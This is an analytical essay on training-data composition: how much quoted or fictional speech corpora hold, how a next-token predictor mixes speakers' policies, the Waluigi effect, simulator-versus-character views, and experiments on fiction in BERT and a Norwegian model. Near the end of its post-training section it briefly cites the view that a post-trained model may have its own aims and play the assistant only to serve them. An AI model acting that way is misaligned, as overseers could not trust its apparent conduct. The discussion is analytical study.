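The Pile, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2020, combined 22 sources and published the weight of each. Three collections of books made up about 15 per cent of the corpus. Film and video subtitles made up about 2 per cent, the forums Stack Exchange and Hacker News nearly 6 per cent, and chat logs from the Ubuntu channels just under 1 per cent. Together these sources were roughly a quarter of the corpus, although many of the books were non-fiction.

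Google's report on its model PaLM (2022) gave a much higher figure for conversation. Half of PaLM's 780 billion training tokens came from social media conversations in many languages, and 13 per cent came from English books. The report did not break down the conversations by site or number of participants.

The journalist Alex Reisner examined the books used to train Meta's LLaMA (2023) and, according to Roland and So, found that about one-third of some 170,000 titles were fiction. Meta reported that books made up 4.5 per cent of LLaMA's training mix. If a third of that was fiction, book-length fiction made up about 1.5 per cent of the tokens. This assumes that novels are about as long as the other books, and that the one-third share also holds for the Project Gutenberg books included in the 4.5 per cent. This is close to the 1.9 per cent that Wettig and colleagues found for creative writing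 on the web, so a model trained on both books and web text might get about half its fiction from each.

### From pages to quoted words

Counting text by document label overstates the amount of speech in fiction and leaves out the speech in news. WebOrganizer would count all 56 words of the passage about Victor and Ines as creative writing, but only 17 of them, or 30 per cent, are inside quotation marks, and nine of those are Victor's. A news report that quotes a minister at length adds nothing to the creative-writing or transcript shares.

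To estimate the share of all tokens that a quoted or invented speaker says, one can multiply each format's share of the corpus by the fraction of its text that is such speech, and add up the results:

quoted share = Σ_f w_f × q_f

Here w_f is the share of tokens in format f, and q_f is the fraction of those tokens that the document attributes to a quoted or invented speaker. Direct quotations and characters' lines count, but indirect speech does not, because the person reporting it chose the words. In an ordinary forum post, only lines copied from someone else count, since the rest is the poster speaking for himself. Transcripts of interviews, hearings and films count, while a lecture or solo podcast is closer to an author's own text.

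The table uses Wettig and colleagues' shares for the cleaned corpus. The quoted fractions are guesses, with a low, middle and high value for each format.

| Format | Share of tokens (%) | Guessed quoted fraction: low / middle / high | Middle contribution (% of all tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 0.15 / 0.30 / 0.45 | 0.57 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 0.10 / 0.20 / 0.35 | 1.80 |
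| Other non-fiction writing and organisations' news | 10.0 | 0.05 / 0.10 / 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 0.01 / 0.03 / 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 0.02 / 0.05 / 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Audio transcripts | 2.5 | 0.20 / 0.60 / 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Everything else | 45.4 | 0 / 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.45 |

The middle guesses add up to 6.4 per cent of all tokens, the low guesses to 2.6 per cent and the high guesses to 12.9 per cent. The true figure is probably nearer the middle than either end, because the seven guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. A shared mistake about what counts as speech could cause that, however.

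The estimate depends less on the choice of quality filter than on the guessed fractions. With the same middle fractions, it is 5.6 per cent for the text that FineWeb-Edu selects and 8.4 per cent for the text that DCLM-fasttext selects. News and transcripts contribute most of the uncertainty, so counting the quoted words in a few hundred pages of each would improve the estimate more than refining the fiction figure would. A count based on quotation marks would still miss free indirect discourse and the dialogue in novels that don't use quotation marks.

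When a character narrates a novel, the whole text could count as invented speech, not just the dialogue. Counting all creative writing this way would raise the middle estimate by only 1.3 points, to 7.8 per cent, because creative writing is such a small category.

On these figures, lines in stories and poems make up less than a tenth of all quoted or invented speech. Film scripts among the transcripts would raise that share somewhat, but most of the speech comes from real people, such as officials in news reports and guests in interviews. Some of these people lie, and some of the writers who quote them know it. WebOrganizer's categories do not separate quotations the author endorses from those the author rejects, so the share of tokens in rejected quotations is unknown. The 0.57 per cent from creative writing would include both Victor's line and the lines of honest characters.

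If the middle estimate held for the 4.51 trillion Common Crawl tokens in Olmo 3's mix, about 290 billion of them would be quoted or invented speech, including about 26 billion in creative writing. Even the low estimate gives about 116 billion, which is more than all of Olmo 3's midtraining data. The real numbers may be lower, since the Olmo 3 team favoured science and software pages.

### What the public figures leave out

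The developers of the leading closed models do not publish mixtures like the ones above, but there are indirect ways to estimate them. Wettig and colleagues mention work from 2024 that inferred the composition of a private corpus from its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A tokenizer's rules depend on which strings of characters were common in the text used to build it. This evidence is limited because that text can be a sample that differs from the final training mix. Kandpal and colleagues built their tokenizer from a 600-gigabyte sample.

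The number of books in training data is uncertain for legal as well as commercial reasons. Kandpal and colleagues point to numerous copyright lawsuits against developers and to takedown demands that affected The Pile. A company that has licensed a publisher's list or is being sued has reasons to keep its titles private. However, only a very large number of novels would change the overall share of fiction much. A hundred thousand novels of 100,000 words each come to about 13 billion tokens, or 0.2 per cent of a mix the size of Olmo 3's. Repeating them seven times would raise that to about 1.5 per cent, which is still less than the gap between the two quality filters, which left 1.3 and 5.4 per cent creative writing.

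The amount of machine-written dialogue is harder to estimate. Kandpal and colleagues avoided text generated by language models because its legal status is unsettled, while Olmo 3's midtraining data contains about 57 billion tokens of synthetic text, equal in size to about 1 per cent of its pretraining mix. Only some of this is conversation, and other developers may use much more or much less. Ordinary web pages contain machine-written text too. Olmo 3's crawl runs to the end of 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT, and its source table does not separate human writing from machine writing. One model may have written both sides of an interview, and WebOrganizer would put that interview in the same category as a real one.

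## Whose policy the predictor learns

Training adjusts one set of weights to fit every speaker in a corpus, whether quoted speech makes up 3 per cent of it or 13 per cent. Researchers have given several answers to the question of whose behaviour the model learns.

The simplest answer is that the predictor learns the policy of the average writer. On this view, a language model is a blend of everyone on the internet, and some who hold it conclude that the model can never be cleverer than the people it copies. The AI-risk writer Yudkowsky (2023) argued against that conclusion in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. One reader replied that skilled Google engineers had defended the conclusion in conversation, arguing that the internet is only as intelligent as humans.

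Andreas argues that a predictor infers what sort of person probably wrote the text so far and continues as that person would, rather than as an average writer would. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, focus on the current speaker and describe a chatbot as playing a character. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, think a capable model is best understood as a predictor of the world in which people write texts, so it learns no particular person's policy.

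These answers are more similar than they seem. They differ mainly in how they treat who wrote a text and who is speaking in it, which the text often doesn't state.

### Two hidden variables

Write c for the text so far and x for a possible next token. Let a stand for an author and s for a speaker in that author's text. A predictor that handled both unknowns perfectly would give x the probability

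p(x | c) = Σₐ P(a | c) · Σₛ P(s | a, c) · πₐₛ(x | c)

Here P(a | c) is the probability that author a wrote the text, P(s | a, c) is the probability that speaker s says the next word if a is the author, and πₐₛ is that speaker's policy. The formula gives a mixture of the speakers' policies. Each policy depends on the author as well as the speaker because two novelists would write a poisoner's dialogue differently. In a court transcript the author hardly matters, so the formula reduces to a sum over the speakers.

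Suppose a line about the deadly mushrooms begins "They are" and can only continue with "safe" or "not safe". Victor says "safe" 90 per cent of the time and Ines 10 per cent, and each is equally likely to be speaking. If the line doesn't name its speaker, the probability of "safe" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

Expected loss here is in bits, which use base-2 logarithms (one bit is about 0.69 in the natural logarithms used earlier). Predicting a fair coin toss gives an expected loss of 1 bit. If the text names the speaker, the predictor can use that speaker's policy, and the expected loss falls to −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The table compares this with the loss of a predictor that copies one speaker throughout.

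| What the predictor does | Probability of "safe" on Victor's lines | On Ines's lines | Expected loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages the two speakers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Uses Victor's policy for everyone | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.74 |
| Uses Ines's policy for everyone | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.74 |
| Follows the name on the line | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 |

A predictor that copies only one speaker does worse than one that copies neither, because it is confidently wrong about the other half of the lines. This is true even if it copies Ines, the honest speaker. So when the names are visible, the loss favours learning both policies and switching between them.

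The author matters when the text has not yet shown what kind of document it is. Suppose a page opens with people looking into a basket of deadly mushrooms, and the predictor gives a probability of 0.25 to a thriller and 0.75 to a safety leaflet. In the thriller, Victor has the next line with probability 0.6 and Ines with 0.4, and the chance of "safe" is 0.58. In the leaflet, the next line belongs either to an expert, with probability 0.8, who says "safe" 2 per cent of the time, or to a neighbour repeating a myth, who says it 80 per cent of the time. The chance of "safe" in the leaflet is therefore about 0.18, and the overall chance across both kinds of document is about 0.28. If the next word is "safe", the probability of a thriller rises from 0.25 to 0.52, so the word is evidence about the author as well as the speaker.

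### What one lie does to the next line

The same arithmetic applies to a speaker's honesty. Suppose a new character talks about mushrooms that the narrator has called deadly, and the predictor gives a 0.2 probability that he is a liar. A liar calls them safe with probability 0.9, while an honest speaker does so by mistake with probability 0.05. Before he speaks, the probability that he will say "safe" is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22.

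Now he says it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that he is a liar becomes

P(liar | "safe") = (0.2 × 0.9) / 0.22 ≈ 0.82

and the chance that he says it again is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.05, or about 0.75. One false sentence has more than tripled the probability of another.

| What the character has said so far | Probability that he is a liar | Chance that his next line is false |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.22 |
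| One false line | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Two false lines | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| One false line, then one true line | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| One true line | 0.03 | 0.07 |

A character who tells the truth once may still be a liar, because liars also tell the truth sometimes. The text changes which policy the predictor uses, but not the weights or the policies themselves.

Andreas tested whether a network would learn this sort of inference. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each for the imaginary encyclopedia described earlier, whose authors believe one set of propositions, another set, or both. He then trained a small recurrent network on the articles, without author labels. Recurrent networks are an older design than the transformers behind current models. A simple classifier identified the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token 98 per cent of the time.

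That is probably about as well as anyone could do. Suppose each token is one proposition, and the two sets of beliefs are the same size and don't overlap. An author who believes both sets will draw the first five propositions from the same set one time in sixteen, and will then look just like an author who believes only that set. Authors who believe both sets write a third of the articles, so even perfect inference would fail on about 2 per cent of articles.

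When Andreas had the network generate articles, 31 per cent fitted the first type of author, 33 per cent the second, and 36 per cent only the type who believes everything. Each type had supplied a third of the training data. When he set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, it generated that type's propositions 89 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that next-token training can produce several policies and a way to choose between them without labels. But the training data had only three types of author and no quotations, so the experiment is much weaker evidence about models trained on novels and news reports.

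Text that a model writes itself raises a further problem. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the model as holding a prior over possible scenes and characters, which the prompt updates in a roughly Bayesian way. The essay is named after the villainous double of the Nintendo character Luigi. It argues that conversations tend to shift from a well-behaved character to its opposite and seldom shift back.

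A commenter on *The Waluigi Effect* doubted that this would hold for a perfect Bayesian reasoner, and the mushroom numbers support the doubt. If the predictor writes the character's first line, it produces "safe" with probability 0.22, which moves the probability of a liar to 0.82. Otherwise it produces "not safe", which moves it to 0.03. The weighted average of the two outcomes is 0.2, the same as the starting probability, so the probability of a liar does not rise on average, even though it rises sharply in the conversations where the character says "safe".

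Small errors in a real model can add up to a drift. Suppose that, when writing for an honest character, the model wrongly calls the mushrooms safe 10 per cent of the time, but reads its own text as if honest people did so only 5 per cent of the time. After one line, the average probability it gives to the character being a liar rises from 0.2 to 0.23. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post makes a similar point about chess, following an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If a model wrongly writes that a queen has been captured, it continues as though that were true, and its later moves get worse. Another commenter replied that most prompts are unusual text too, and asked why a model's own words should take it further from its training data than a user's do. Both could be right for different models, since the drift depends on how often a model makes errors and how well it recovers.

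### The simulator and its characters

Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to illustrate how the possibilities narrow. A chatbot asked to think of an object does not pick one at the start, though the user will suppose that it has. The model only writes answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, and each answer rules out some objects. If the user gives up and asks what the object was, the model names something that fits. If the user regenerates that reply, the model may name something else that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues add that a model with a hidden notepad could write down its choice at the start.

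"Role Play with Large Language Models" suggests that a chatbot has a distribution over characters that fit the conversation, rather than a single character it settles on and then plays. Each new line narrows the distribution, so the chatbot is more like an actor improvising than one following a script. The paper calls the characters simulacra and the system that generates them the simulator, terms borrowed from a 2022 online essay. The simulator is the base model together with the procedure that draws tokens from it.

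Victor lies to his guests, but that doesn't mean the simulator lies to anyone. Shanahan and colleagues hold that the simulator has no beliefs or goals, and that a base model has no authentic voice beneath its characters. When a user provokes a chatbot into making threats, they say, this shows that the model can produce unpleasant characters, but it is a mistake to infer a hidden personality with its own plans.

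Defenders of this view compare the simulator to the laws of physics. A student who fails an exam obeys those laws throughout, but nobody attributes the student's ignorance to them. The comparison helps up to a point, but a model's weights, unlike the laws of physics, contain facts about mushrooms, and every character the model writes depends on those weights. If the model had learned from its training data that death caps are harmless, Ines would get it wrong too.

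Shanahan and colleagues use this to separate several ways in which a chatbot can state a falsehood. It may make something up, and then repeated sampling tends to give quite different answers. It may play an honest character using wrong information stored in the weights. A model whose training data ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup will name France as champions every time. Or it may play a deceiver, whose answers can be just as consistent for any one listener but will change with the listener. In their example, a dishonest car dealer lies about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age.

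To predict a liar like Victor well, a model has to use what he thinks his guests know, and can't just reverse an honest speaker's answers. If Victor were sensible and knew that Ines was a pharmacist, he would be unlikely to tell her that the mushrooms were safe.

Hubinger and colleagues think that larger models, at least, simulate more than a single person such as the author of the text. What people write depends on their surroundings and on other people, so a model needs some representation of both to predict the text. They expect the model to represent the writer's immediate surroundings in most detail and distant things more roughly. They compare the text to the output of a camera pointed at the world, where the "camera" is the whole process by which somebody writes something, a website publishes it, and a developer collects, filters and tokenizes it. A prompt is then a set of observations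 from which the model infers their probable causes.

In one example, Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model with some post-training, a title promising a full solution to the AI alignment problem (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). The model replied that unfortunately no single solution exists. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model wrote an introduction claiming to present the solution. One explanation is that the ARC label made a different kind of author more likely. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the introduction may only imitate a document that claims to have the answer, and may not be the model's best attempt at finding one.

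### Prediction and imitation

Yudkowsky thinks that "imitator" and "simulator" are both the wrong words for these models. His main argument is that it can be much harder to predict a text than to produce one like it. He supposes that somewhere on the internet there is a list of large numbers, each followed by the two primes that were multiplied to make it. Anyone can write such a list by choosing the primes first, but a model that predicts the primes from the number before them has to factor that number.

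He makes the same argument about mistakes. Training teaches a model to predict which errors people will make, not to be error-prone in the way they are. An actress who knew someone well enough to play all their mistakes would not have to be as foolish as they are. Likewise, a model that predicts that an amateur will confuse two species of mushroom may be able to tell them apart. The skill of an individual speaker therefore doesn't limit the skill of the model that predicts them.

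Yudkowsky adds that most of the difficulty may lie in working out exactly who is talking. He doubts that a model combines a general ability to be any person with a lesser process that decides which person to be. In terms of the mixture formula, finding P(s | a, c) may be harder than applying πₐₛ.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in a reply to Yudkowsky that "predictor" was the best description, but said the loss doesn't settle whether the model does its most useful reasoning in order to predict what a person would say or by predicting what a person would say. He suggested asking a model for the outcome of a news story both directly and by predicting how a person would reason about it step by step. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability must come from having copied the steps people take.

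Jan Kulveit, another researcher who replied, objected that the behaviour a loss function would ideally reward is a poor guide to what a limited system will learn. He pointed out that human brains also predict their sensory input, which in principle is as hard as predicting the internet. A limited predictor has to use its resources where they improve prediction enough to be worthwhile. He divides human errors into systematic and random ones. The easiest way to predict a systematic error is often to reproduce the process that leads to it, which amounts to imitation. Predicting random errors would take far more resources than the gain in accuracy would justify. If he is right, a model would learn something quite like Victor's reasoning about his guests, since lies told for a purpose are systematic, but would not learn to predict his slips of the tongue.

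A discussion of chess under the same post shows how a predictor might learn a policy that nobody in its data follows. One commenter argued that a model trained only on human games would learn to play like a human, and that a program built to win would easily beat it. Tom Shlomi replied that some records give the winner before the moves, so a user could prompt the model to continue a game that White wins. Suppose that in one position White's players choose a quiet move 80 per cent of the time and win 40 per cent of those games, and choose a sharp move 20 per cent of the time and win 80 per cent. The sharp move then appears in a third of White's wins from that position. A predictor prompted with a White win should therefore play it a third of the time, though perhaps no player in the collection does. The first commenter still considered this pattern matching on human games, and thought it unlikely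 to catch up with the best chess programs.

Yudkowsky's title is about what the models are, but most of his argument is about the task developers train them on. A later reviewer of the post complained about this mismatch. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* treats the emphasis on prediction as a confusion of levels, because people are also predictors at the level where AI systems are. That seems right, so any argument from the training loss to what the model contains needs further steps.

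### Testing the argument

The case for many policies can be set out in four steps:

1. The true conditional distribution, meaning the real frequencies of next tokens after each text, gives the lowest possible expected loss.
2. That distribution depends on who is speaking.
3. So a good predictor has to tell speakers apart.
4. So it learns many policies and uses the context to choose between them.

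Step 1 is a theorem. If q is the true distribution and p the model's, the expected loss splits into two parts:

expected loss = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

H(q) is the entropy of the true distribution and the lowest expected loss any predictor can reach. KL(q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when p equals q. On the lines that name Victor or Ines, the lowest possible loss is 0.47 bits, and a predictor that answers 0.5 every time loses another 0.53 bits.

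However, the theorem is about expected loss over an unlimited supply of text, and a corpus is finite. Most long passages occur in it only once, with one continuation, so a model would get the lowest loss on the corpus by memorising it and giving probability 1 to whatever came next. Whether the model learns something more general about poisoners depends on the network, the amount of training and how much other text there is to fit.

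The "true" distribution is also only the distribution of the text the developer collected. Reporters usually quote liars after someone has caught them, and thriller writers make their poisoners lie in ways that readers can detect. A model that perfectly predicted the liars in its corpus might still predict liars in general poorly.

Limited capacity weakens the argument further, since the gain from telling speakers apart is small on average. Suppose, using the earlier middle guess, that 6.4 per cent of tokens are quoted or invented speech, and that one such token in ten depends on the speaker as strongly as "safe" does. Telling speakers apart would then save about 0.003 bits per token over the whole corpus. But the training pressure to do so is at full strength on the tokens where the speaker matters, and a corpus of trillions of tokens contains a great many of them. Large models probably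 have enough capacity to learn the distinction. A small model might reduce its loss more by using that capacity to learn grammar.

Step 2 is clearly true of "safe" and "not safe", but it is false of many other words. For example, Victor and Ines both follow "They" with "are". A predictor can pool all its speakers for such words without predicting them any less accurately.

There is also more than one way to divide a distribution into speakers. An unnamed line that is "safe" half the time could come from Victor or Ines with equal probability, or from a single character who tosses a coin. Telling these possibilities apart takes at least two lines by the same speaker. If the speaker is Victor or Ines, the chance of a second "safe" after the first is 0.82, while for the coin-tosser it remains 0.5. The predictor therefore learns whatever division into speakers makes the next words easier to predict,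 which may not match the people a human reader would list.

One objection to step 3 is that surface cues may be enough. A model could learn that a reassuring word tends to follow "smiled and said" in passages about poison, and so predict Victor's line well without a real representation of Victor. It would go wrong on a story in which an honest cook smiles, and training would correct it only as often as such stories appear. Experimenters can test whether a model relies on such cues by changing the cue while keeping the speaker the same.

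The evidence from 2022 and 2023 was mixed. In an example from Andreas, a GPT-3 model continued the words of a narrator who never ate grilled cheese before her mother died by having her explain that her mother always made it for her as a child. Hubinger and colleagues asked a similar model to judge whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often rejected excerpts dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, so the date affected its guess about the text's source. But it also accepted a report of snow in New York in July, and one about midterm elections in a year that had none. These models used some of the evidence about a text's origin but missed clues that most readers would catch. Current models are far more capable, and their failures are likely to be subtler.

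Step 4 needs a qualification for texts that leave the speaker unclear. When a line has no name on it, the best prediction is an average, here 0.5, which matches neither character. The average does no lasting harm if the predictor then updates on each word. If it writes two lines for the same unnamed speaker, they will contradict each other 18 per cent of the time, as two lines from Victor or Ines would. A predictor that kept using the average without updating would contradict itself half the time, and would have learned a policy that belongs to no one in the text, as one would expect from the "average writer" answer. How closely a model resembles this second predictor probably depends on how much of the context it can use.

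Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a model represents its characters explicitly. Christiano doubts that models first work out whom to simulate and then simulate them, although he thinks much of their ability comes from copying human reasoning. The four steps support the claim that a good predictor's output will change with the speaker in roughly the way the mixture formula describes, but they don't establish that the network contains separate parts for the policies and for choosing between them.

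### Before anything selects a speaker

Does a base model that has learned many policies have any disposition of its own before a prompt selects one of them? A few words determine whether it writes for Victor or for Ines. Shanahan and colleagues would say that only the characters have dispositions, and Andreas takes the same view of beliefs.

But the weights on the speakers are also a stable property of the model. Suppose two models have identical policies for liars and honest people, but one starts with a probability of 0.2 that a new character is a liar, as above, and the other with 0.02. With no other evidence, the first produces a false "safe" 22 per cent of the time and the second about 7 per cent. After a single false line, the first produces another 75 per cent of the time and the second only 28 per cent. Anyone who used both models would say that the first was more inclined to lie,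 or at least quicker to start. The training data helps to set these starting weights, so a corpus full of liars could affect a model's conduct even if the model never confused a liar with anyone else.

One objection is that no prompt is neutral, because every prompt is evidence of some kind of document. Even with an empty prompt, a base model starts writing something like a web page. The probability of 0.2 would then apply only to mushroom stories and might be quite different for medical leaflets. This is a fair objection to calling a base model honest or dishonest overall. It is weaker for a particular kind of prompt, such as a user's question to an assistant, where the starting weights could be fairly stable and matter a great deal.

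Unlike pretraining, post-training is meant to favour one character. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) compared base models with versions that developers had adapted into chat assistants, mainly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of the preference alignment described earlier. The adapted models were consistently worse at predicting text, as one would expect if they had begun to use one speaker's policy where they should use several. In the mushroom example, using Ines's policy for everyone raises the loss from 0.47 bits to 1.74, even though her advice is better.

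The loss of predictive skill doesn't show whether post-training only shifts the weights towards one speaker or also rewrites the policies. *Predicting vs. Acting* also reports that the adapted models still fell short of their base models after further training on ordinary text prediction. A shift in weights alone should be easier to undo, so some of the policies may have changed or been lost. Shanahan and colleagues allowed that the distinction between simulator and character might start to break down in fine-tuned models, and Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether prediction is the best way to understand models after RLHF. More recently, Marks and colleagues have contrasted the view that a post-trained model is like an operating system, running the assistant as a character and having no aims of its own, with the view that it has its own aims and plays the assistant only to serve them.

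## Fictional characters as their author's model of people

Post-training favours one character, but a model builds its characters from its training text, and some of the people described most fully in that text are fictional. The model learns how Victor behaves from what a novelist thought a poisoner would do and say, whereas it learns about a real poisoner from trial records and news reports that quote him.

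### Real liars and written ones

Levine (2014) defines deception as intentionally, knowingly or purposely misleading another person. By this definition, the novelist deceives nobody when she writes a scene in which Victor misleads his guests. She knows that the mushrooms are deadly and has decided who will eat them, and she describes the basket before Victor speaks so that the reader can follow what is happening. A real poisoner wants nobody to know what he is doing, and a skilled one sounds like any host bringing in a dish.

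Levine allows that a person may recognise a statement as deceptive only after making it. A novelist can write a character who lies in this way, but the novelist has chosen the lie.

Real lies are also mixed with more truth than fictional ones. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) studied 2,084 truthful and deceptive statements and found that lies took up on average only 32 per cent of the words in a deceptive statement. Victor's nine words contain nothing that the reader has reason to believe. Everyday deception mostly takes subtler forms, but about 64 per cent of the research reports covered by *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) examined outright fabrication. Collections of real lies can therefore mislead a predictor too.

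### What a plot does to its people

A model that predicts that lies in novels will be exposed has learned something true about novels. It makes a mistake only if it applies the pattern to real people. How often that happens depends on how well it distinguishes one kind of document from another.

**Exposed lies.** Readers of a murder story usually learn who lied. Outside fiction, many lies may never come out, and the rest take time. A companion page to a Bloomsbury textbook contrasts this with entertainment media and gives second-hand figures in which, of the lies people eventually discovered, about 4 per cent came out within an hour.

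The mistake a predictor could make here is to trust people whom nobody has caught. Suppose that one claim in five is a lie, that 90 per cent of lies in novels come out by the last page, and that 30 per cent come out in life. These numbers are invented. The probability that an unexposed claim is a lie is then

in novels: (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.02

in life: (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 0.15

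A predictor that applied the novelist's rate to real people would underestimate the lies among unchallenged claims by a factor of about six.

In *The AI Fiction Paradox*, Elkins (2026) uses the term "narrative causation" for a plot logic in which events should surprise readers when they happen and seem inevitable afterwards. Authors create this effect by foreshadowing. Jane Austen makes Wickham evasive in *Pride and Prejudice* long before the reader learns what he has done, and mystery writers introduce the killer as a casual dinner guest. A language model trained on such stories could learn to expect that small oddities in people usually turn out to be important, although in life most do not.

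Novels do contain some idle details. Elkins recalls the critic Roland Barthes's discussion of a barometer that has no role in the plot of a Flaubert story and is there to make the room seem real. But the author chose even these details, and a predictor has no record of the thousands the author left out.

**Stated motives.** When the narrator says that Victor picked the mushrooms to poison his guests, the reader can rely on that as his one motive. Characters are also easier to read from their behaviour than real people are. In a romance quoted by Roland and So, a man clenches his jaw, "a telltale sign he wanted to argue", and the woman watching him is right. In laboratory tests, people judging from behaviour whether someone is lying are right about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A predictor that learned psychology from romances would treat faces as revealing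 intentions and every act as having a reason short enough to state in a clause.

Authors tidy conversation in a similar way. An appendix to *TVShowGuess* (2022) explains that fictional dialogue is supposed to develop a character or advance the plot, and that the author controls all of it. No one controls a real conversation, and the speakers can't go back and change an earlier remark to suit the ending. Film conversations are also short. The 3,104 analysed in *Statistical laws and linguistics differ in naturalistic video and fictional conversations* (2025) average about 156 words, far fewer than the recorded video conversations in the same study. *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2015) describes film dialogue as more compact and less garbled than ordinary talk, but cites research that found the two similar. A predictor that learned only from scripts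 would probably be wrong about the purpose of conversations more than their wording, because it would predict that each one settles something.

A fictional genius can think faster than his author, who may spend a month on a deduction that he makes in ten seconds. A novelist can also make her fictional champion play like a grandmaster by copying the moves of a published grandmaster game. But a character can't have a better idea than any his author has worked out or found. In a negotiation or a palace plot, the author also writes the opponents, and she makes them fall for the plan to suit the story.

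From fictional geniuses, a predictor could learn how people imagine brilliance, for example as speed, certainty and impatience with slower colleagues, and that elaborate plans usually work. To predict such a character, a model needs to know only what the character's author could think of, so Yudkowsky's argument that a predictor may need more skill than the person it predicts gives little reason to expect the model to become brilliant itself.

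### What fiction has that transcripts lack

A transcript of a real dinner like Victor's would contain his reassurance but not what he believed. A trial might later establish that he knew about the poison. But only Victor could say what he was thinking as he carried in the dish, and his account would be unreliable because he had already lied.

A novel can put a character's knowledge, intention and words side by side, so a language model trained on it gets direct examples of someone saying one thing while believing another. This is the core of Elkins's case for fiction, which she says shows decisions "from the inside out rather than the outside in". She adds that novels follow people as they misread one another and correct themselves, while non-fiction often reports only the conclusion. Novels also track several characters who each know part of what is going on.

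The argument's weakness is that the inner thoughts are invented too. They are evidence of what a writer believes about poisoners, adjusted to what readers will accept. Real people also write about their own thoughts in diaries, memoirs and personal blogs, and the web has far more blog text than creative writing. But bloggers publish only the thoughts they are willing to share, so fiction may still be the better source on shameful ones.

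Elkins cites developers' behaviour as indirect evidence that books are valuable. Meta trained models on pirated books despite internal warnings about the legal risk, and in one internal exchange books were called "actually more important than web data". But Books3, one of the collections involved, was mostly non-fiction. Elkins accepts that the court record doesn't establish whether fiction itself improved any model.

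### The two BERT models

To isolate the effect of novels, Roland and So trained two versions of BERT, Google's 2018 model, on 2 billion words each. They trained the Wiki Model on Wikipedia alone, and the Full Model on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia plus 500 million words of novels from Smashwords, a site for self-published books. BERT fills in a hidden word from the words on both sides rather than predicting the next word, so Roland and So tested both models by hiding words one at a time in passages that neither had seen.

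| Test passages | Wiki Model: accuracy | Full Model: accuracy | Wiki Model: loss | Full Model: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 65% | 63% | 1.72 | 1.88 |
| Novels | 54% | 66% | 2.38 | 1.66 |

Including novels in the training data lowered the Full Model's accuracy on Wikipedia by two points and raised it on fiction by twelve. Roland and So report a gain on fiction of 1.03 bits per word. Because they kept the total at 2 billion words, the Full Model was also trained on a quarter less Wikipedia text, which may explain some or all of its loss there.

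Even on Wikipedia, the Full Model did consistently better on a small group of words. These included:

- the pronouns "you", "your", "he", "him", "she", "her", "herself" and "them";
- words for thinking and talking, such as "know", "want", "say" and "asks";
- words for possibilities, such as "could", "would", "something" and "nothing";
- the word "eyes".

The Full Model did worse on some names, and "michelle" and "ronnie" were among the five words with the largest declines. Roland and So infer that fiction improved the model's ability to keep track of a person through a text, since a pronoun refers to somebody already introduced. A simpler explanation is that novels are full of pronouns, so the Full Model saw more of them in training. The five words with the largest declines also include "scorer" and the pound and euro signs, which don't fit either explanation well.

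The difference is more vivid in the fifty sentences that Roland and So had each model generate by repeatedly hiding and refilling words. About half of the Wiki Model's sentences sounded to them like a gentleman scientist with an interest in state policy. One concerned elections in British India and another the dummy nest of an unnamed bird. The other half read like a database of popular culture, with chart positions and ice-hockey fixtures. About half of the Full Model's sentences contained dialogue, and another quarter described characters' thoughts or actions. In one, a speaker says "because i blame you" and goes on to mention "dating people and killing the culprits".

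Roland and So then looked for the passages in unseen novels on which training with fiction had helped most, taking one from each of fifty writers. Every passage had more than one character in it, and most came from a turning point, such as a quarrel, a reconciliation, a sex scene or a fight. The jaw-clenching comes from a passage in which the hero visits the heroine in hospital after a car accident. These are the extreme cases, and the largest gains would be expected in such scenes because Wikipedia has few of them. Still, the model learned how characters respond to one another under pressure, and it learned this from books whose writers arrange such moments.

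The experiment provides less evidence about real people. Roland and So tested the models on an encyclopedia and on novels, so their results don't show whether the Full Model became better or worse at predicting an interview or a diary. BERT is also tiny by current standards, and 2 billion words is less than a thousandth of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. A far larger model trained on plenty of real conversation need not rely as much on romances to model people.

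### Fiction in larger models

De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, measured the effect of fiction separately in a larger model. The Norwegian government wanted evidence for a scheme to compensate authors, and the National Library of Norway had digitised almost every book in Norwegian. The team trained a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on a corpus that excluded publishers' books and newspapers. They then trained it for 10,000 more steps on each of nine sets of this copyrighted material, and compared the results on 28 tasks.

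| Added text | Words in the set (billions) | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction books | 5.3 | −1.40% |
| Non-fiction books | 12.4 | +3.22% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 | +6.37% |
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | 20.3 | +6.52% |

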